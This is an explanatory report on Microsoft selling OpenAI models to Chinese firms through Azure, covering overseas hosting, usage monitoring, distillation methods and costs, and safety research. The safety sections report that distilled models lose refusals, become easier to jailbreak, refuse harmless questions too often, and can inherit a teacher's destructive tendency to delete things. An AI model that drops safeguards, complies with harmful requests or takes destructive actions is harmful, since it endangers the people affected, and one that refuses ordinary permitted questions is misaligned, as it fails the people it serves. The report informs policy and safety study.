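# How Microsoft controls access to OpenAI models for customers in China: overseas data centres, usage monitoring and company-only sales

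## What does Microsoft sell to customers in China, and under what arrangement?

Microsoft sells companies in China access to AI models from OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT and the GPT series. OpenAI does not sell the models there itself. Microsoft sells them through Azure, its cloud computing business, and the largest reported buyer is ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok. Anthropic, a rival American developer, also declines to sell to companies in China, and Microsoft does not offer Anthropic's models there.

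OpenAI's best models are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable available at a given time. The core of such a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its owner's involvement. Azure customers never receive the weights, which stay on Microsoft's computers. A customer's software sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface) and gets answers back. The computers are in cloud regions, each a group of data centres in one place, such as Singapore.

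Microsoft runs the models it sells to customers in China only in data centres outside the country, monitors their use with automated systems, and sells only to established companies. Most public knowledge of how these controls apply in China comes from *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a Bloomberg article by Ford and Hawkins published on 18 June 2026. Microsoft has confirmed on the record that the data centres are overseas. Ford and Hawkins reported the monitoring without naming a source, and relied on one person familiar with the matter for the company-only rule.

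### From the 2024 block to the 2026 talks

By mid-2024 OpenAI's services were officially unavailable in mainland China and Hong Kong. According to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*, users there often reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks or third-party apps, and developers used proxy servers. But OpenAI had not strictly enforced this restriction, and Chinese companies could still build their own applications on its API. In late June 2024 OpenAI said it was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported places. The block was due to start on 9 July.

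PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models* reports a Microsoft spokesperson's statement that nothing had changed in the company's Azure OpenAI Service in China. The spokesperson said that eligible customers could still use models deployed in regions outside China, and that OpenAI, as an independent company, made its own decisions. Microsoft's Hong Kong office gave the South China Morning Post nearly the same statement about its own customers, whom Microsoft had been serving since March 2023.

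This statement is the strongest evidence about the arrangement because Microsoft made it on the record. It shows where the models run and that Microsoft applied some eligibility test in 2024, though the spokesperson's reported words don't define the test.

As of March 2024, TikTok was paying Microsoft almost $20 million a month for OpenAI's models, according to a Techyes article citing a source who spoke to the technology news site The Information. That was nearly a quarter of the revenue of Microsoft's AI cloud business.

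Little more became public until June 2026, when Ford and Hawkins described the sales in detail, named four Chinese buyers and reported the controls. Microsoft and OpenAI declined their requests for comment.

On 18 November 2026, The Information reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, primarily to use OpenAI's models (*Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*). It cited two people with knowledge of the situation. The same day, the US House Select Committee on the CCP asked Microsoft for a briefing (Moolenaar, 2026). A day later, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the deal was not complete and that ByteDance had not yet responded (吕, 2026, *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* ["ByteDance plans to add $500 million to its Microsoft cloud contract"]). Neither company appears to have announced a signature,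 a change of terms or a withdrawal by early December 2026, so the outcome is best treated as unknown.

### How much Chinese companies buy

ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on track in June 2026 to spend more than $1 billion a year with the company, people familiar with the matter told Ford and Hawkins. 吕 estimated nearly $1 billion, excluding the deal under negotiation. Both figures combine AI and cloud services, so spending on OpenAI's models is lower by an unknown amount. The $20 million a month in 2024 covered only TikTok's spending on OpenAI's models, so comparing it with these totals can't show whether usage quadrupled.

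The other significant buyers Ford and Hawkins named are Ant Group, a financial technology company; Meituan, best known for food delivery; and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. All three also train their own AI models, as does ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao is widely used in China.

The best evidence of how fast Microsoft's AI sales in China are growing is a transcript of an internal sales meeting in July 2025, which Bloomberg reviewed. Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told employees that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory. It had about tripled in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, after rising 400% the year before. Taken literally, a 400% rise is a fivefold increase, so the two years together would multiply the starting revenue by about fifteen. The starting figure is not public, and it may have been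 small. Althoff was also speaking to his own sales force, and he was upbeat. He called it "pretty awesome" that Microsoft was "the one company bringing" America's west coast and China's east coast together.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave Congress a much more modest figure, saying that China accounted for about 1.5% of the company's revenue in 2024. The two claims are compatible, because his figure covers everything Microsoft sells in China, including Windows and Office, and predates most of the fiscal year in which Azure's AI revenue there tripled. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's Chinese revenue includes what companies like ByteDance spend on their business abroad.

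A "customer in China" may have its headquarters in Beijing but use the model in a product for people in Brazil or Indonesia. Much of the Chinese companies' spending supports their expansion outside China, according to the people who spoke to Ford and Hawkins. *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, supports this account. Microsoft has closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in China in the past five years, and it considered leaving altogether in 2023, when some executives saw too much geopolitical risk for too little return. Three people told Reuters that it stayed because it had built a profitable business serving Chinese companies that need Western technology to manage their overseas operations. Two of them added that it wanted continued access to Chinese engineers.

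How the buyers use the models is much less clear. Microsoft markets them for purposes from software development to automated customer service. ByteDance, Meituan and Tencent did not answer Bloomberg's questions, and Ant Group said that its core products do not rely on external models. In November 吕 reported that Microsoft believed ByteDance uses OpenAI's models mainly for tasks that include software development. This is a secondhand account of the seller's impression, and it may not cover all of ByteDance's main uses.

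### Why Microsoft can set its own sales policy

Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which allows it to run the models on its own computers and sell access to them as an Azure product. Ford and Hawkins say this "unique partnership" is why Microsoft is free to decide who may buy in China.

Under the agreement that OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure had the exclusive right to offer its API, until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined point at which AI would match people across most work. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced new terms. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now serve its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share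 of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of how its technology progresses. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reads that last condition as the end of the clause on artificial general intelligence. She also notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, so Microsoft was largely approving what OpenAI already did.

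The most important term for sales to China is the length of Microsoft's licence, which runs for six more years and no longer depends on a technical milestone that OpenAI might reach sooner. The end of Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI also matters. The published terms suggest that OpenAI no longer receives a direct share when ByteDance pays Microsoft for GPT models, yet OpenAI still bears much of the loss if a customer copies them. Microsoft would bear some of that loss too, since it is a major shareholder in OpenAI, with a stake of roughly 27% in October 2025.

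The April announcement does not mention China, which customers Microsoft may serve or where it may run the models. It is only a few bullet points long, and the contract behind it may well cover all three. People familiar with the arrangement told Ford and Hawkins that, under its agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft keeps the models out of data centres in China for fear of theft. If they are right, OpenAI has a contractual say over where its models run but much less over who uses them.

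OpenAI has at times told Microsoft privately that Microsoft is not doing enough to stop Chinese companies from copying its models through distillation, according to people who described the discussions to Ford and Hawkins. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The complaints suggest that OpenAI has no veto over Microsoft's customers, since with one it would have little need to complain, but the published terms do not settle the question. Ford and Hawkins could not establish what policy changes, if any, OpenAI had asked for.

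By November, OpenAI's reported complaints to Microsoft had become more pointed. According to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026), a Next Web summary reposted by ChinaTechNews.com, OpenAI had told Microsoft in recent months that Chinese firms were distilling its models, and was angered by the prospect of a larger ByteDance contract. The Information did not report that ByteDance itself had distilled the models, but in 2023 the journalist Alex Heath reported that it was "secretly using" OpenAI's technology to build its own language model. OpenAI has not publicly repeated any of its reported complaints to Microsoft, and everything known about them comes from unnamed people.

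### How the account of the controls changed in retelling

Many readers will have read about the three controls only in summaries of the Bloomberg article, and these summaries differ from the article in ways that affect the meaning. One example is the summary by the Korean outlet Digital Today, which based it on a report by the cryptocurrency site Cryptopolitan.

| Point | Ford and Hawkins (Bloomberg) | Digital Today |
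|---|---|---|
| Overseas data centres | Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI keep the models out of China, for fear of theft (people familiar with the arrangement) | Microsoft has customers use overseas data centres "to reduce risks" |
| Monitoring | Automated monitoring helps to prevent customers from building competing products (no source given); customers in China face no heightened monitoring (people familiar with the process) | Microsoft "said" that it checks usage patterns automatically; nothing on the lack of heightened monitoring |
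| Who may buy | Only established companies, in keeping with local regulations (one person familiar with the matter) | Mainly existing corporate clients; no mention of regulations |
| OpenAI's complaints | Unclear what policy changes, if any, OpenAI sought | OpenAI reportedly asked Microsoft to strengthen safeguards |
| Limits of the controls | Complete prevention is impossible (the reporters' own statement) | "Experts" point out that fully blocking distillation is difficult |

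The biggest change in Digital Today's version is the purpose it gives the controls. It presents overseas hosting, usage monitoring and company-only sales as steps Microsoft takes to reduce risk, which makes them look like a single safety programme for the Chinese market. The Bloomberg article doesn't support that. In that article, each control has its own origin. Overseas hosting comes from a contract with OpenAI, the company-only rule follows Chinese regulation, and the monitoring is no stricter for customers in China than for others. Particle.news' *Microsoft Sells OpenAI Models to Major Chinese Tech Firms Through Azure*, an automated news digest, also lists the three together, and it gives the monitoring the broad aim of limiting "misuse", whereas Ford and Hawkins wrote only of competing products.

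The sourcing also changed. Microsoft had declined to comment to Bloomberg, but Digital Today's version presents the company as vouching for the monitoring. Ford and Hawkins wrote in their own voice, citing no expert, that nobody can completely prevent companies from using OpenAI's models to help build their own, for instance by generating synthetic data, which is training material written by a model instead of people. Digital Today attributed this point to unnamed "experts" and softened "impossible" to "difficult". The claim may well be correct, but the experts add no evidence for it, since they seem to have been added in the retelling. Cryptopolitan or a translator may be responsible for some of these changes.

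*ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, omits Bloomberg's "generally" from its headline, and its summary says ByteDance spends $1 billion a year "mostly on OpenAI models". Bloomberg's sources had said that ByteDance's AI purchases were largely of OpenAI models, but not how its total bill divides between AI and ordinary cloud services.

In November, accounts of Microsoft's talks with ByteDance made them sound more alarming than The Information's report, which had described an addition to an already large contract. The House committee wrote that Microsoft was negotiating to let ByteDance use OpenAI's models, and the summary of CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) described Microsoft as considering whether it "could allow" such use. Both gave the impression that ByteDance was about to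 gain access for the first time, but its subsidiary TikTok had been paying Microsoft for OpenAI's models since at least March 2024.

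## What harms are the controls meant to prevent?

According to Ford and Hawkins, the overseas hosting is meant to guard against theft, and the monitoring against competing products. Neither purpose covers the risk, faced by any seller of a frontier model, that a customer may use it for cyberattacks, weapons work or surveillance. A wrongdoer must do something different to cause each harm, so a control that stops one may not stop another.

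| Harm | What the wrongdoer needs | What would count as prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A way into the computers that hold them, by hacking or through an insider | No copy ever leaves the owner's control |
| Distillation | Permission to send many requests, and computers on which to train | Nobody collects enough useful answers to improve a rival model much |
| Harmful use | An account and a model that will answer, sometimes only once | The model withholds the dangerous help, or the provider cuts the user off in time |

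Stealing a model's weights causes the most complete loss, because the thief gets the whole model without paying to train it and can run it where no provider is monitoring its use. Mahmood's (2026) testimony to Congress, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, named compromised insiders and hacking as the most serious routes. His strongest example is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing more than two thousand pages of AI trade secrets, though these were documents rather than weights. Mahmood also cites insiders who believe that foreign states regularly steal weights, which is much weaker evidence. An Azure account is little help to a thief because it gives customers only the model's answers.

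Harmful use is harder to prevent, partly because people who intend harm can use another company's model. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report describing break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Refusals by OpenAI's models could not have stopped those break-ins. A provider's safeguards therefore matter most when its model is clearly better than those anyone can download.

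Safeguards can also hinder honest customers. OpenAI launched its current top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter protections against cyberattacks, which it said may constrain some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Surveillance poses a different problem because it can involve ordinary office tasks, such as sorting messages by topic or matching names across two lists. The model may have no reason to refuse them, and whether they are harmful depends on who is asking and why.

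### Distillation in its original form

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Their insight was that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers contain useful information. For example, an image-recognition network may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A student that matches these probabilities learns how the teacher generalises, as well as which label it ranks highest.

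The network first computes a raw score zᵢ for each possible answer i. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, which makes the unlikely answers easier to learn from. If three answers have scores of 6, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 98%, 1.8% and 0.2% at a temperature of 1, and 63%, 23% and 14% at a temperature of 4.

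Training then adjusts the student to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −λT² Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log qᵢ(T) − (1 − λ) log qₖ(1)

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, and k for the correct answer. The first term is large when the student departs from the teacher's softened probabilities, and the second when it gives the correct answer a low probability. The weight λ balances the two, and Hinton and his colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the second. They included T² because a higher temperature shrinks the first term's effect on training by roughly that factor. In a language model, the possible answers are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss adds up over every position in the text.

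In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network also learned from the probabilities the large one assigned to each digit, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training material. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

### What a customer can do through an API

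API customers cannot use this method, because they don't receive the probabilities it needs. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), and says that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data. The student learns from the teacher's text alone, and the loss becomes:

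L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The prompt is x, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer. Training raises the probability that the student would write each of those tokens, given the ones before it. This is the second half of the 2015 formula, with the teacher's words in place of the correct answer. The student no longer gets the probabilities the teacher gave to other words, so it learns less from each example.

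*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1, shows how a developer builds such a training set. DeepSeek used its own models, so nobody's permission was at issue, but a customer could follow the same steps with somebody else's:

1. **Choose prompts.** DeepSeek gathered questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, many with answers that a computer can check.
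2. **Collect answers.** It had the model answer each reasoning question several times.
3. **Filter them.** It kept only correct answers and threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.
4. **Fine-tune.** It continued the training of an existing model on the questions and answers that were left.

DeepSeek had about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing and translation. It used them to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), citing DeepSeek's own documentation, describes ordinary fine-tuning on the written samples. A note in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says the work used the teacher model's token probabilities, but this appears to be a mistake. Training on the written samples alone makes the R1 students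 fair evidence of what text can transfer.

### Strong models as graders and advisers

A strong model can also help train a rival without supplying any text to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A simple program can score a maths answer, but an essay needs a judge, and a strong model can do that job cheaply. DeepSeek used its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge. The model rated pairs of answers four times, in random order so that neither position had an advantage, and DeepSeek kept the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a separate scoring model on 66,000 such pairs. A company could use GPT instead of DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI says that some have used its models to filter data and imitate human feedback, as Mahmood reported.

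Another option is to use the strong model as an adviser. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model could consult a stronger one while it practised long tasks, and saw only the stronger model's replies. When tested afterwards without the adviser, the student succeeded 59.8% of the time. A version that only imitated the responses from those consultations reached 55.4%, and one that learned only from its own unaided successes reached 52.1%. Imitation therefore produced less than half of the first student's improvement over the unaided version.

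Developers also use synthetic data for much more routine jobs. DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test cases for coding problems. Interconnects calls synthetic data arguably the most useful tool in a researcher's daily work. It says most distillation is fairly benign and uses a model to clean up or refine data the developer already has.

The harm therefore lies in distilling a model without permission. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, calls authorisation "the key distinction" and defines its concern as the use of deception or evasion to reproduce a competitor's abilities. The US and Chinese governments both accept distillation itself. A White House official called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of building open models, according to LawAI, and China's Ministry of Commerce calls the technique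 neutral and common, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The think tank's definition fits Microsoft's customers poorly, because a company that buys openly through Azure does not need fake accounts. Any wrong would lie in how it uses the answers.

### How much text it takes, and what that costs

Suppose a company wanted a training set as large as R1's, with 800,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each. Those 8 billion tokens would cost $80,000 at $10 per million, which is what OpenAI charges for output from GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday work (*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). A distiller would probably prefer the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, whose output costs $40 per million tokens both from OpenAI and on Azure (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

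| Case | Tokens generated | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens per example, from Sol | 8 billion | $10 | $80,000 |
| 10,000 tokens per example, from Astra | 8 billion | $40 | $320,000 |
| R1's actual average of 5,355 tokens, from Astra | 4.3 billion | $40 | $172,000 |
| 10,000 tokens per example, from Astra, keeping one answer in four | 32 billion | $40 | $1.28 million |

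These sums use list prices from November 2026 and count only output. Prompts add little, since 800,000 of them at 500 tokens each would cost $3,200 at Astra's input price of $8 per million tokens. The last row matters more because a careful distiller discards many answers, though the rate of one in four is a guess. If the bill also covers reasoning that the customer never sees, each usable token costs more. The cost could also be lower, because OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the earlier GPT-6 Astra at half price for batches of work that can wait, and large customers may negotiate discounts. These sums also exclude the cost of training the student model.

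Even the most expensive case would cost about what TikTok reportedly paid for two days' use of OpenAI's models in early 2024. But fine-tuning sets have grown since R1. According to Interconnects, the set for Olmo 3, an American open model, had 20 billion tokens, and a set ten times larger would be reasonable. At Astra's price, 200 billion tokens would cost $8 million, still less than 1% of ByteDance's reported yearly spending with Microsoft, so price alone will not deter companies of this size.

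### How much ability carries over

The R1 students are still the clearest public demonstration. Epoch AI compared their scores with the teacher's on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Size here means the number of weights in use at any one time.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
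| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to its teacher, and even the smallest solves most of the MATH problems. The students fall furthest behind on harder mathematics and science. The smallest student's 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, DeepSeek also reported that its students did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning.

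Epoch AI concludes from these scores and some looser comparisons that distillation can perhaps cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability several-fold, and by much more for a single narrow skill, though it calls the evidence weak. It also doubts that the savings can offset the tenfold lead in computing power that the richest American developers have over many rivals. Distilled models may do well on the tests they were tuned for but worse in general, particularly on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

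The R1 results overstate how easily a distiller could copy OpenAI's models, because R1 shows its full reasoning, while OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning or gives a summary. Hiding the reasoning limits distillation but doesn't prevent it. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that student models trained on summaries from commercial frontier models still gained some ability. They also tested defences that alter a teacher's answers to make them less useful for training. Earlier tests had assumed that the distiller trains on every answer equally. When the student instead gave more weight to the most useful answers, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose by roughly half. They concluded that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop".

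### Does Chinese progress depend on distillation?

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee hold that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. Mahmood supports this view by noting that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by a steady margin of about seven months, which he argues is better explained by copying than by independent innovation. This inference is weak, because a steady lag could also result from a roughly constant gap in computing power, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation. Mahmood concedes that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate, and SCSP warns that test scores don't show whether progress is home-grown or copied.

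Individual cases are just as hard to settle. When US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for its model Kimi K3, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A Reuters review in November found Chinese developers training smaller models on the outputs of American models, but it is uncertain how common or important this is (News Made Clear, 2026, *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports*).

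*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues in detail that people exaggerate the importance of distillation. According to the post, developers use answers copied from another model mainly to get their own model started on a kind of problem. The large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts and another model's text is of little use. The post also argues that Chinese companies could pay human experts to write the starting examples, as American ones do, but choose distillation because it is cheaper. The researcher's company trains on other models' outputs, which gives him an interest in playing down the harm but also direct experience of the method.

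His best evidence is R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. This shows that a developer can train a model to reason well without copying a teacher model's reasoning step by step, though R1-Zero may still have benefited from American models in other ways. Mahmood notes that DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model, often identified itself as ChatGPT, so the training data probably included some of ChatGPT's text.

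How much distillation helps may also depend on the company. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese developers, and would hurt independent ones more than large technology companies like ByteDance, which have valuable data of their own. If so, Microsoft's biggest customers in China are among those with the least to gain from copying GPT, though copying would still save them time and money. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that distillation deserves attention partly because it is easier to curb than other ways in which American technology helps Chinese developers. Copying that brings only a modest benefit can still be worth preventing if it is easy to prevent.

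### Does safety training survive?

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but research suggests that a distilled copy often would not inherit those refusals, which makes such copies more worrying. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found a systematic loss of safety in the models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In *DART* (2026), a distilled model learned the original model's reasoning ability but not the unstated constraints that kept the original's outputs safe.

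A student model can also lose safety training it already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation using only harmless tasks made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Those experiments adjusted only a small set of added weights and did not cover code or mathematics, so the size of the effect in a full training run is unknown.

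Deliberately copying the refusals doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three small models on a teacher's refusals and found that they became easier to trick into harmful answers. When trained only on simple refusals, two of the three became safer instead, so the choice of examples explains part of the result. All three got worse at mathematics either way. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also found that safety data from another model sometimes improved a student's safety but consistently weakened its reasoning.

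*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models did better than ordinary instruction-trained ones on one kind of privacy attack, leaking private information 50% of the time, against 97%. But they also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, against less than 1% for the ordinary models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests a reason for this unevenness. In one model distilled from R1, refusal depended largely on the model's opening sentence, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned to imitate the form of deliberation without all of its function.

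A student model can also pick up unsafe behaviour from its teacher. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models learned from teachers that tended to delete things. Students of one size deleted things 35.5% of the time, up from 1.2% before distillation, although the rate varied widely between training runs.

Nearly all of this research used small, openly available models, and the students' developers were not trying to remove safeguards. A company that distilled GPT without permission might well care less about preserving them. Its filter would probably discard refusals anyway, since a refusal is not a correct answer. If it then published the weights, others could strip out any remaining safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee says this costs a few thousand dollars in computing for one recent Chinese model. The teacher's refusals still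 offer some protection, because the student can't copy an explanation of how to make a weapon if GPT declines to give one. However, general skill in chemistry or programming can pass to the student through harmless questions.

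## What does serving the models from data centres outside China protect?

Overseas hosting protects the weights of OpenAI's models by keeping every copy off computers in China. It does little to stop distillation or harmful use, because both depend on the model's answers, which reach the customer wherever the model runs.

### The path of a request from Beijing to Singapore

A company in Beijing first creates an Azure resource, which is an account for AI services tied to one region, and deploys a model in it. Ford and Hawkins gave Singapore as an example of where such customers connect. Azure provides an endpoint, the web address to which the company's software sends requests. Each request then goes through five steps:

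1. **The prompt leaves Beijing.** The company's software sends it over the internet. Encryption protects it on the way, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, a 2024 version of its documentation.
2. **Azure checks the sender's credentials.** The request carries either a secret key or a temporary credential from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft recommends Entra ID because developers then don't have to write keys into their code. The credential shows which customer is asking, but the person who wrote the prompt may be one of that customer's own users.
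3. **Filters check the prompt.** Separate models classify it by type of harmful content. Customers with advanced requirements can change how strict the filters are, or let them run in parallel with the answer to save time.
4. **The model computes an answer.** This happens on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft says the model itself stores nothing from the exchange.
5. **The answer returns to Beijing.** The filters check it too, and the company's software receives the text.

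Prompts, answers and any files the customer uploads cross the border, but the model's weights stay outside China, even if the customer has fine-tuned the model on its own examples. Microsoft says that fine-tuned models stay in the customer's tenant, which is its own section of Azure. The customer can use the fine-tuned model there but doesn't receive a copy of the weights.

Some requests from Chinese companies may never pass through China. If ByteDance uses GPT in an app for people in Indonesia, the servers that send the prompts could be in Singapore. This may be common, since much of the Chinese buyers' spending reportedly supports business abroad, but there are no public figures.

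### Why the models are absent from Azure's data centres in China

Azure has data centres near Beijing and Shanghai, but Microsoft does not operate them. Microsoft describes Azure in China as a physically separate cloud that Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology runs and sells. This company is a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center, and Microsoft calls it 21Vianet. Customers sign contracts with 21Vianet or one of its resellers.

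Chinese telecoms law requires cloud providers to hold a permit that only locally registered companies with less than 50% foreign investment can obtain, according to a Microsoft white paper. 21Vianet therefore runs the service, using technology it licenses from Microsoft. The first two regions opened in March 2014. Microsoft says they are physically separate from its global cloud because of Chinese regulation as well.

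To offer GPT in these data centres, Microsoft would have to put the weights on computers that a Chinese company operates. This is consistent with Ford and Hawkins's account that fear of theft is the reason for the ban in Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI, though neither company has published those terms.

Microsoft lists speech recognition, speech translation and synthetic voices among the services available in three of Azure's Chinese regions, and says it aims to match what Azure offers elsewhere. Some AI models are evidently acceptable there, so a general reluctance to run AI in China would not explain why Microsoft serves OpenAI's models from abroad. Those models are far more valuable to a thief than the speech models, and they belong to another company.

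Microsoft's published tables are consistent with the reported ban. In June 2026, they listed five Asia-Pacific regions where customers could deploy OpenAI's models, in Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, but none in mainland China or Hong Kong. The absence of mainland China is weak evidence, because Azure there has its own catalogue of services. The best confirmation is still Microsoft's 2024 statement that its customers in China use models deployed outside the country.

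### Where a request to Singapore actually runs

Azure customers choose among three main deployment types, which differ in where Microsoft may process prompts and answers. A request sent to an endpoint in Singapore may therefore be processed elsewhere.

| Deployment type | Where Microsoft may process a request | Choice of models |
|---|---|---|
| Regional | In the geography the customer chose, such as Japan | Narrowest |
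| Data zone | Anywhere in the United States, the European Union or the Asia-Pacific zone, depending on the zone chosen | Wider |
| Global | In any Azure region where the model is deployed | Widest, and usually the first to get new models |

With all three types, Azure stores data such as uploaded files in the geography the customer chose. The types differ only in where Azure processes requests. Even with the regional type, Microsoft may move work between regions in the same geography. If a customer chooses Japan, for example, it could process a request in Tokyo or Osaka.

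Until July 2026, customers who connected through Singapore had little choice over where their prompts were processed if they used a recent model. The June tables show GPT-5 and its successors there only as global deployments. Regional processing was available for older models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A prompt that a Beijing company sent to GPT-5 through Singapore might therefore have gone on to Sweden or the United States.

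The Asia-Pacific data zone, which Microsoft launched that month, lets customers keep processing within the region. Hamamoto (2026), in *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?*, compared what Microsoft promised on its web pages in September. Customers could create data-zone deployments in the same five regions as before, including Singapore. But Microsoft had not published a fixed list of processing locations, and it reserved the right to add regions without notice. The choice of models was also much smaller. For customers using the Tokyo region, Hamamoto counted 37 entries for pay-as-you-go global deployments and five for the data-zone equivalent.

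Microsoft's wording for the new zone allows processing in "any Asia Pacific nation", which, read literally, includes China. The reported agreement with OpenAI and the physical separation of 21Vianet's cloud keep the models out of China. The deployment types don't, because they are promises to customers about their own data and were never meant as promises to OpenAI about where its weights are.

It is unclear whether Microsoft restricts which deployment types customers in China may use. Its guide to deployment types has no separate rule for these customers, so all three types may be open to any customer that Microsoft accepts, though individual contracts could be stricter. The choice would matter to a company that must keep its data within certain countries, but it hardly affects distillation, because the customer receives the same kind of answer from each type.

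### How overseas hosting fares against five threats

The table compares the present arrangement with running the same models in 21Vianet's data centres.

| Threat | What overseas hosting changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying of the weights | Removes the need to put a copy on a Chinese company's computers | Hacking and insiders at data centres elsewhere |
| Access by local staff | Keeps 21Vianet's employees away from the machines | Microsoft employees with access to the weights, wherever they work |
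| Legal compulsion by Chinese authorities | Leaves no machine in China that holds the weights and that officials could seize | Pressure on Microsoft's staff and business in China |
| Distillation | Almost nothing | The customer can still collect answers and train on them |
| Harmful use | Almost nothing | The customer can still ask for help and act on it |

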